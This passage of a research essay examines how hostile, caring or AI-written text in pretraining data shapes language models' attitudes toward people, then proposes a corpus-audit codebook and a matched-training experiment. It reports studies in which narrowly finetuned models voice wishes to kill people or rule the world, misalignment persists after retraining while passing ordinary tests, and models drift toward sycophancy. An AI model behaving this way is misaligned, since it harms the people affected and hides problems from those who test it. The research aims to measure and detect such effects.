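But these base models all predate most of the growth in AI-written text, so one trained mainly on 2026 crawls might behave differently. Counting a telltale phrase like "as an AI language model" also misses most AI writing, because the phrase doesn't appear in text such as a post by an invented food blogger. A base model could therefore pick up an assistant's tone without calling itself an assistant.

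### What developers remove and what they add

Researchers worry most about model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose variety and quality. *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that developers should presume any large crawl is contaminated and should measure how badly before training on it. One known remedy is to keep human text alongside the AI text, but *SynthSentry* notes that this requires telling them apart. Using only old crawls avoids the problem, but the model learns nothing from them about recent events.

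AI text need not be harmful if developers choose it carefully. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) describes research in which careful selection reduced the risk of collapse or even improved the models. Many developers now add synthetic documents on purpose:

- *Recycling the Web* (2025) had a model rewrite web pages and mixed the results with ordinary web text in equal amounts, which improved performance.
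- *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) turned web text into structured documents such as tutorials.
- *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) produced 32 billion tokens of model-written textbooks for midtraining.

Rewriting probably removes a good deal of hostility. If a forum user answers a question about a leaking tap and calls the questioner an idiot, a tutorial based on that answer would likely keep the advice and drop the insult. Developers who rewrite pages to raise benchmark scores may therefore make their corpora more polite without intending to.

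### A friendlier default or only better manners

AI text does little to dilute outright hatred, which tempers the hope that each generation of models will start from a kinder default than the last. If 0.3% of human-written pages promote hatred or violence and no AI-written pages do, an AI share of 24% lowers the total only to about 0.23%, a change of less than half a bit in log odds.

AI text could have more influence on the pages that most resemble an assistant's work. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and 43.8% of them had at least one top-ten result from a site written mostly by AI. If a chatbot's character comes largely from people who answer questions online, replacing impatient experts' answers with more patient ones written by chatbots could make that character friendlier, even if the rest of the corpus stayed the same.

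Later models may learn good manners from AI-written text without learning any concern for people. HackySackGame.com, once an unused address, later hosted AI-written advice on injuries. An article there could wish readers a speedy recovery even if nobody had checked that the advice was safe. Dolezal and colleagues see the cheerfulness of AI text as a symptom of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A model could learn that habit along with the courtesy.

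Politeness may also become a weaker sign of goodwill. When a person writes a long, patient answer to a stranger, their effort is some evidence that they care. A chatbot can produce thousands of such answers for a site owner who only wants advertising money. Courtesy is less closely linked to care for the reader in text that mixes the two, so a model trained on it could become more polite while learning less about kindness.

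Post-training could make either effect hard to see. Dolezal and colleagues expect post-training to avoid most of the influence of AI-written web pages, because developers generate fresh data for it. But it also makes nearly every assistant polite, so a polite reply is weak evidence for either reading. Developers who train one model on web pages and another on rewritten versions of them already have most of what they need for a better test. They could give both models the same post-training, ask each to plan the reservoir, and check whether each plan mentions the families in the valley.

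## What attitudes toward people trained models show

If models reproduced the attitudes in their training text proportionally, a base model and an assistant built on it would both promote hatred or violence in roughly 0.3% of what they write. Nobody seems to have measured exactly this, but researchers have tested both kinds of model for ill will. The results for base models are compatible with proportional copying, but the results for assistants are not, because a little further training can change them enormously while the pretraining text stays the same.

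### What base models write

Gehman and colleagues got toxic passages from unprompted models in 2020, but the worst of 100 passages would almost always be toxic even if models wrote toxic text only as often as it appeared in their training data. If 4.3% of GPT-2's passages were toxic, the same share as in its training documents, the chance of at least one in a batch of 100 would be 1 − 0.957¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The result shows that the models could write abuse but is weak evidence of how often they did.

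*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* gives a more useful average for the Olmo 3 base model. The researchers had it continue neutral openings such as "If Alex had to advise someone on getting ahead in their career quickly". A second model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for evil, meaning an active effort to harm or manipulate people, and the average was 1.6. Another judge's scores averaged 1.8 and were spread about as widely as if 1 continuation in 50 had scored 90 and the rest had scored 0.

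One in 50 is several times the share of hateful pages on the web. But the openings describe people with choices to make, and some invite ruthlessness, such as one about Alex's business competitors. A random web page is less likely to do either, so a fair comparison would use openings drawn at random from the corpus.

### How early "evil" takes shape

A persona vector is a model's average internal activity when it writes as a character with some trait, minus its average activity when it writes as a character with the opposite trait. Adding the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait in its output, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

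The researchers could extract a working vector for evil after 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Earlier snapshots were too incoherent to test. If 0.3% of those tokens came from hateful pages, as in FineWeb, the model had by then been trained on about 40 million tokens from such pages, along with an unknown number of fictional villains and crime reports.

The early start doesn't mean that evil is especially common in the text, since humour had barely formed by the end of pretraining even though jokes are presumably more common on the web than malice. Evil may be easier to write than humour, because a threat is enough to make a crude villain, while a joke takes timing and some knowledge of what the reader expects.

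Vectors from the base model also made the finished assistant's answers more evil. Random changes of the same size to the base model's activity had almost no effect. Preference training (DPO) weakened the vectors' effect more than any other stage of post-training, but did not remove it. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that most of the evil vectors from its pretraining had almost no effect on its assistant version.

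### How assistants judge people's motives

Assistants can judge motives more charitably than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the doctor's motives on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of 867 people.

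When the doctor reported the fraud, the model rated his concern for others about a point higher than people did and his self-interest about a point lower. It also rated his wish to harm the colleague 0.5 to 1 point lower. Four Claude models and five older models from several developers showed broadly the same pattern.

The difference was larger in open answers. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5–16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, depending on what the employee did. Gemma did so in 0–1% of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to 55–93%. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair, it stayed at 0–7%.

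Post-training might have taught the model to recognise malice without mentioning it. To test this, Wu and Shi used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one property in a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions with different motives, and applied them just before the model gave its rating. The table shows the results for a doctor who reported the fraud inside the clinic, on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

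| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

If the model had been hiding a suspicion of malice, the internal reading for a wish to harm would have been clearly higher than the rating. The gap was small and could easily be chance. For duty and concern for others, the rating was much higher than the internal reading. The probes can miss information that the model stores in another form, but they responded when the researchers added a grudge to the story.

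None of this shows that the charity comes from pretraining. Wu and Shi also tested the base version of Gemma, but its ratings hardly distinguished texts that stated a motive from texts that stated the opposite, so the planned comparison was uninformative. The base model's internal reading for a wish to harm was no higher than the assistant's. This hints slightly that post-training did not erase an earlier suspicion of malice, but only two of the base model's layers passed the checks for that reading. They did not give the base model the open question, which would have been a more natural test for a system that continues text.

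Charity toward a whistleblower is also different from goodwill toward people in general. When the doctor kept quiet, Gemma rated his concern for others 0.85 points lower than people did. All of its open answers about the insurance employee who kept quiet mentioned self-interest, compared with 81% of people's answers.

In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) found that trust in five assistants, including GPT-5, depended heavily on which person the assistant was reading about. Describing a manager as benevolent rather than not raised the assistants' ratings by 3.3 points on average, and people's by 1.5. Some of the assistants also favoured older and male loan applicants.

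### Hostility after narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of coding tasks in which the assistant supplies code with security holes. The examples contained no threats, but when the researchers asked the model unrelated questions, its answers sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

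Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they repeated the study with the eight questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. The table shows average alignment scores for some of the questions, where 100% is fully aligned.

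| Subject of the question | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| The model's wish | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| Being ruler of the world | 66.8% | 96.7% |
| Gender roles | 87.9% | 98.3% |
| A dinner party | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Feeling bored | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Having had enough of a husband | 91.4% | 93.5% |

A tester who asked only about boredom and husbands would hardly have noticed the change.

The effect also depends on the model and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after such training in all four model families it tested, which included two very large Qwen models. Smaller models can become misaligned after training on other material. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment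 with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterward, 17–35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned.

### Where the hostile character comes from

Insecure code contains no speeches about ruling humanity, so the model must have learned to write them elsewhere, most likely in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this by describing a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, which it calls a "toxic persona", that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters.

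Vetter and colleagues looked for similar patterns in open models. Amplifying one such pattern in a copy of Gemma 3 27B that had received only harmless further training made 62% of its answers misaligned. The team then searched a million web pages from Dolma 3 for the text that activated these patterns most strongly, and found fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political blogs. This doesn't prove that such pages created the patterns, and Gemma's actual training text isn't public.

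Training models directly on the pages did not reliably make them misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that had also become incoherent in a third of its answers. Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4% when trained on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful training may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role instead of creating a new character. This would fit the persona selection model.

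The extra training may wear away the assistant's good behaviour and expose the base model underneath, but this can't be the whole explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested base models, which had no assistant training to lose, and at least two became more misaligned after training on insecure code, although each did so in only one of two runs.

The two copies of GPT-4o had the same pretraining text, but one gave misaligned answers nearly forty times as often as the other, so the share of hostile text in the corpus can't explain the difference. Pretraining apparently made the model able to write as hostile characters, and later training affected how often it did.

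### Whether retraining removes it

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. They measured how harmful the models' answers were, counting only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. They also asked the models to choose between harmless and harmful actions. Both scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

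| Stage | Answers, trivia | Choices, trivia | Answers, code | Choices, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistants | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| After retraining | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

After retraining, the trivia models almost always chose the harmless action when asked what they would prefer to do, but their worst answers were still much more harmful than those of the original assistants. Testing only their preferences would have made the problem look nearly solved.

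*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes remaining misalignment that is harder to detect. Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Only 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but it still occasionally gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks.

### What a "net attitude" could mean

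These results make it hard to say that a model simply likes or dislikes people. The same assistant can be generous about a whistleblower and harsh about a silent witness, and a retrained assistant can pass every ordinary test but turn hostile when given a coding prompt. Any overall measure of a model's attitude should therefore be reported with the situations it covers.

One workable definition of a model's net attitude toward people is its average conduct over a stated set of situations. Testers would sample many answers in each situation and score each from −1 to +1. An answer would get +1 if it protects or helps the people affected, 0 if it makes no difference to them, and −1 if it harms them or ignores harm that it should have prevented. The net attitude is then:

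net attitude = sum over situations of (weight of the situation × average score in it)

The weights add up to 1 and represent how often each situation arises or how much it matters. An invented assistant shows how much they can change the result:

| Situation | Average score | Weight for a chatbot | Weight for a planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a bereaved user | +0.9 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
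| Judging a colleague's motives | +0.5 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Planning the reservoir | −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Net attitude | | +0.85 | −0.38 |

The scores are the same in both jobs, but the assistant's net attitude is friendly in one and unfriendly in the other. The third situation matters because it tests for neglect. Questions about wishes and motives, like those in the studies above, can't show whether a model would forget the families in the valley.

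A natural way to test a base model's attitude toward people is to have it continue a random sample of openings from its training corpus. Its overall balance of hostility and goodwill should then roughly match that of the corpus. There is no similar reason to expect a match for an assistant, because the situations it responds to come from its users and developer, and post-training has changed its responses.

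An average can also hide rare disasters. A model that scores +0.8 in 999 of 1,000 equally weighted situations and −1 in the other has a net attitude of just under +0.8, even if it controls a city's water supply in that one situation. Testers should report the worst situations along with the average, and look for more of them using prompts that resemble the model's training data.

The definition deliberately covers only what a model does and leaves out what it wants, so it can't settle the worry that Yudkowsky and Soares raise. But researchers can use it to compare two models, or the same model before and after a change to its training text, as long as they keep the situations and weights fixed.

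## How to measure a corpus's stance toward humanity

To find out whether a model's attitude toward people comes from its training text, researchers first need to know how much of that text is hostile, indifferent or caring. No one has published such a count. The audit and experiment proposed below combine methods researchers have used for other purposes.

### What to record about each passage

The nearest precedent is Hashemi and Macy (2026), *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, which studied 7 million posts and interactions from Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all AI agents. They had GPT-4o Mini judge whether the author of each post about humans had a positive, negative or neutral opinion of them, or no discernible opinion. The agents' average scores clustered near the two extremes. But this method classifies only the author's opinion, not that of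 a villain or a quoted politician, and it has no label for indifference. Hashemi and Macy also discarded posts without an opinion, so their results can't show what share of all text expresses each opinion.

Stance differs from tone because it always has a target. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy.

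In the proposed codebook, a coder answers four questions about each passage:

- Who is the target: a person, a group, humanity or nobody?
- What is the stance? It is hostile if it expresses ill will, contempt or a wish to harm, and caring if it expresses concern for the target's welfare. It is indifferent if the text plans or recommends something that affects people and gives their interests no weight. Otherwise it is neutral.
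- Who holds the stance: the author, a character or a quoted source?
- Does the text endorse the stance, reject it or pass no judgement?

The table applies these questions to invented examples of hard cases.

| Hard case | Passage | Target | Stance | Holder | Text's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villain | "Let the village starve," said the duke. Nobody wept at his funeral. | Group | Hostile | Character | Rejects |
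| Quoted hatred | The gunman's post called refugees "a disease", police said. | Group | Hostile | Quoted source | None |
| Irony | By all means close the hospice. The dying so rarely vote. | Group | Indifferent | Character (the writer's pose) | Rejects |
| Affectionate insult | Get over here, you useless lump, I've missed you. | Person | Caring | Author | Endorses |
| Low opinion without ill will | People are hopeless at saving, so pensions should be automatic. | Humanity | Caring | Author | Endorses |
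| Courteous contempt | With great respect, the Earth would do well to be rid of us. | Humanity | Hostile | Author | Endorses |
| Harm left out of a plan | Clear the camp by Friday. We'll need two bulldozers. | Group | Indifferent | Author | Endorses |
| Plain fact | Adult humans have 206 bones. | Humanity | Neutral | Author | None |

Coders will still disagree about some passages, such as "Every life contains pain, so the kindest thing would be to have no more children." Here the writer wishes, out of sympathy, for humanity to end. Coders could label the passage as caring and also tick a separate box for texts in favor of human extinction, so that readers can count it as goodwill or hostility.

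The audit's main result would be the share of training tokens in passages that endorse hostility toward humanity. It would report hostile characters and quotations separately, and would also give the shares of indifferent and caring text.

### Drawing the sample

Coders would label passages of up to 300 words but could read the rest of the page. If they labelled whole documents, one hostile sentence could decide the label of a long article.

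The passages should come from the final training mix, because the pool that developers select from can be very different. According to Ettinger and colleagues, only about a third of the documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated web pool contributed anything to the final mix. Other sources are repeated, and the mix contains about 4.5 times as many tokens of mathematical web pages as the pool does. In the Pile, more than 60% of documents are duplicates, which Elazar and colleagues attribute to deliberate repetition of some sources. An auditor who removed those copies before sampling would not be measuring what a model trains on.

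Filtering and repetition can greatly change the hostile share of a corpus. Suppose a pool has a million pages averaging 1,000 tokens, and 1,000 of the pages are hostile to humanity. Of these, 900 are 200-token rants that the quality filter drops, and 100 are well-written 3,000-token essays that the developer includes seven times each. The hostile pages are 0.1% of the pool's pages and 0.048% of its tokens. If the final mix has as many tokens as the pool, hostile text makes up 0.21% of the training tokens.

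A random sample gives the overall rate but finds few examples of a rare stance. In 10,000 random passages, a stance with a prevalence of 0.1% would appear about ten times. The audit therefore needs extra draws from places where the stance is likely, such as passages that mention "our species" or forums about human extinction. Each passage then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

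share = sum of (tokens × repeats × label ÷ chance of selection) ÷ sum of (tokens × repeats ÷ chance of selection)

The label is 1 for a passage with the stance and 0 for any other. Pinterest uses this kind of estimate to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules, with views in place of tokens and repeats. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that favouring risky items when sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels.

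If a sample favours some passages over others, every passage must still have some chance of selection, and the favouring must stay moderate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate favouring made the margin of error 46% narrower. With extreme favouring, the margin was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate favouring, because a few unlikely draws carried very large weights.

### Labels from a model and from people

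People can't read millions of passages, so a language model would apply the codebook to most of them. At least two people would independently label a subset without seeing the model's labels. That subset must come from the same sampling scheme as the rest, because the model's error rates on a handpicked test set may not hold for the corpus.

The people also need to agree with each other, and simple percentages hide disagreement about a rare stance. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 10,000 passages as hostile to humanity. If they never mark the same passage, they still agree on 99.8% of passages. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

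alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In this example, alpha is about 0. If five of the ten marked passages were the same, it would be about 0.5. The two experts who labelled web pages for Mendu and colleagues reached 0.77, and they discussed their disagreements to make the guidelines clearer. Coders might do worse on indifference, because they have to notice what a writer left out.

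The choice of annotator can change the result more than the choice of formula does. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and the model labelled 23.3% of them educational. Correcting for the model's errors changed the figure to 19.5% using the agreed human labels, 12.7% using the first annotator's labels alone, and 24.0% using the second's. An audit of hostility should publish a separate estimate for each annotator.

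People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) studied this on a medical labelling platform. It recommends adjusting how many positive examples annotators see in their feedback, asking them for probabilities instead of yes or no, and then recalibrating those probabilities.

### Correcting the flagged share

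The formula that corrected the counts of AI-written pages also works here. In terms of sensitivity and specificity, it is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of non-hostile passages that the model leaves unflagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that both must use the same unit as the flagged rate, so a sensitivity measured on whole documents can't be used with a flagged rate for passages.

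Suppose the model flags 2% of passages and has a sensitivity of 0.6.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.3% |
| 0.995 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 1.7% |
| 0.98 | 0% |
| 0.97 | Below zero, which is impossible |

With a specificity of 0.98, the model would flag 2% of passages even if none were hostile. A difference of one percentage point in specificity therefore determines whether the corpus seems to contain a lot of hostility or none.

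Measuring specificity that precisely takes many labels. If the model wrongly flags 4 of 400 non-hostile passages, the best estimate of specificity is 0.99, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.974 to 0.997. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to 2.9%.

The formula also assumes that the model makes mistakes equally often throughout the corpus. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, calls its version of this assumption plausible but untested. The study calculated its margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole papers, because comments on the same paper tend to be alike. A corpus audit could resample whole websites for the same reason.

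The formula is nearly useless for a stance that appears in 0.1% of passages. A model with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99 would flag 1.06% of passages, compared with 1.00% if the stance were absent. Dobi and colleagues calculate that even with a specificity of 0.999, about half of the flagged items would be false alarms at this prevalence.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) had this problem when it searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. To solve it, the paper applied the correction only within the reports that a first search had flagged. About 78% of those were real cases, so small errors mattered much less. An audit of a rare stance should likewise have people check the flagged passages and search a sample of the unflagged ones. The re-check of Dolma 3 used a stronger model to check its flagged passages.

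### How many human labels a rare stance needs

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine many model labels with a few human ones. It compares the two kinds of label on a random sample and subtracts the average difference:

estimate = flagged rate in the corpus − (flagged rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose the model flags 2.0% of a corpus as hostile. In a sample of 10,000 passages, it flags 2.1%, while people call 0.3% hostile. The model overcounts by 1.8 points in the sample, so the estimate for the corpus is 0.2%. This is slightly lower than the human figure because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged passages than the corpus. The adjustment is useful if the model is accurate, but it mainly adds noise if most of the model's flags are wrong.

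Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than the older correction formula in large samples. They also analyse a tuned version, which relies less on the model when its labels are poor. Their formulas can be used to calculate how many passages people would have to label to place a true rate of 0.1% between 0.05% and 0.15%. The table assumes a sensitivity of 0.6 and an unlimited supply of model labels.

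| Model's specificity | Human labels alone | Standard version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 15,400 | 158,000 | 14,800 |
| 0.999 | 15,400 | 21,500 | 11,900 |
| 0.9999 | 15,400 | 7,700 | 7,500 |

The first column comes from the usual sample-size formula for a random sample, 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0005². *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) presents prediction-powered inference as a way to cut annotation costs, but the standard version reduces the number of human labels needed only if the model's mistakes are rarer than the stance itself. With a specificity of 0.99, it would need ten times as many human labels as a random sample without the model.

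Searching in two stages would save more labels. Mendu and colleagues first used a deliberately broad prompt to reduce a million pages to about 50,000 candidates. If a similar first pass flags 5% of passages and catches 95% of the hostile ones, about 1.9% of the flagged passages would be hostile. Labelling 2,000 of them should yield about 38 hostile passages and an estimate that flagged hostile text makes up 0.095% of the corpus, give or take 0.03 percentage points.

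People would also have to check the unflagged passages. If they label 5,700 and find nothing hostile, the missed share is probably below 0.05% of the corpus. The two stages together need 7,700 labels, half as many as a random sample would, and put the hostile share of the corpus at about 0.07% to 0.18%. If two annotators each spend two minutes on every passage, the work takes a little over 500 hours in total.

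Design-based supervised learning, a relative of prediction-powered inference, can handle such uneven samples. It divides each human correction by the passage's chance of selection, so passages from heavily sampled parts of the corpus don't count too much. But any method can give margins of error that are too narrow when the sample contains only a few positive examples. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that on a dataset of rare events, its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. Auditors should therefore test their whole procedure on simulated corpora in which exactly 0.1% of passages are positive.

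### From the corpus to the model

Even a perfect audit could not establish what writers privately felt, what is in the corpora that companies keep secret, or whether hostile text affects a model. To test for an effect, researchers would have to train matched models on corpora that differ only in their stance toward people.

*Social Priors* comes closest to such a test. It finetuned copies of Qwen3-32B, a finished chat model, on synthetic documents about people who use AI. Each set of documents covered the same 1,625 scenarios but gave the users a different motive, such as helping others or exploiting them. The model trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the models trained on other motives. When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training tokens, the model's answers matched the documents' view of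 users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

These results show that descriptions of people can change how a model treats them. But the model was already an assistant when this training began, so later post-training had little chance to undo the effect. The documents also described what people are like, which is different from expressing ill will toward them.

A pretraining version could use five corpora of the same size:

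- The original corpus.
- One with hostility redirected. A model rewrites the passages that are hostile to humanity so that they are just as bitter about something else, such as cheap furniture.
- One with care removed. A model rewrites caring passages as neutral ones, except where the writers resemble assistants, as on help forums.
- One with hostility moved. The same hostile opinions now come from patient experts who answer questions.
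- One in which 10% of the text is hostile to humanity, to check that the test can detect an effect at all.

All the models would get the same post-training. If the effect of interest is twice the standard deviation between repeated runs, each corpus needs about six runs. At the $35,000 per model that the *Alignment Pretraining* team paid, the 30 runs would cost about $1 million.

Smaller runs would take less compute but can give misleading results. If researchers shorten training without shrinking a small source, the model sees that source fewer times than in the full run. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) found that shrinking every source by the same factor solved much of this problem in predicting the best mix of web text and Wikipedia articles. With a sixteenth of the tokens, this cut the error in the predicted web share for the largest model from 0.85 to 0.10.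 The study measured how well models predict text, so the method might work less well for attitudes.

Researchers should choose the outcome measure before training, because different measures can give opposite results. In *Social Priors*, the model trained on exploitative users reported less trust in people than the models trained on other motives, yet it sent strangers more money in a game than the original model did. The main outcome could be the net attitude defined earlier, with the situations (including the reservoir plan) and their weights fixed in advance.

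The format of the questions also matters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compared the probabilities that models gave to each option, so that refusals would not leave gaps in the data, and it shuffled the options. But Ettinger and colleagues dropped some yes-or-no tests because models tended to switch between always giving the more common answer and always giving the less common one. The reservoir plan should therefore be a written task.

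The finished assistants' scores would favour the three views as follows:

| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Redirecting the hostility makes the assistant treat people better | There is enough hostility to worry about |
| Removing care makes it treat people much worse, while redirecting hostility changes little | Most text is neutral, helpful or kind, and the model learns from it |
| Only moving the hostility to helpful experts makes it treat people worse | Overall proportions matter little |

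More than one of these could happen, since a model might learn from the bulk of the text and still be especially sensitive to the people it most resembles. If the first four corpora produced equally friendly assistants, the fifth would help explain why. If its base model changed but its assistant didn't, that would suggest post-training had removed or hidden the effect. If even the base model stayed the same, the test was probably too weak to support any of the three views.
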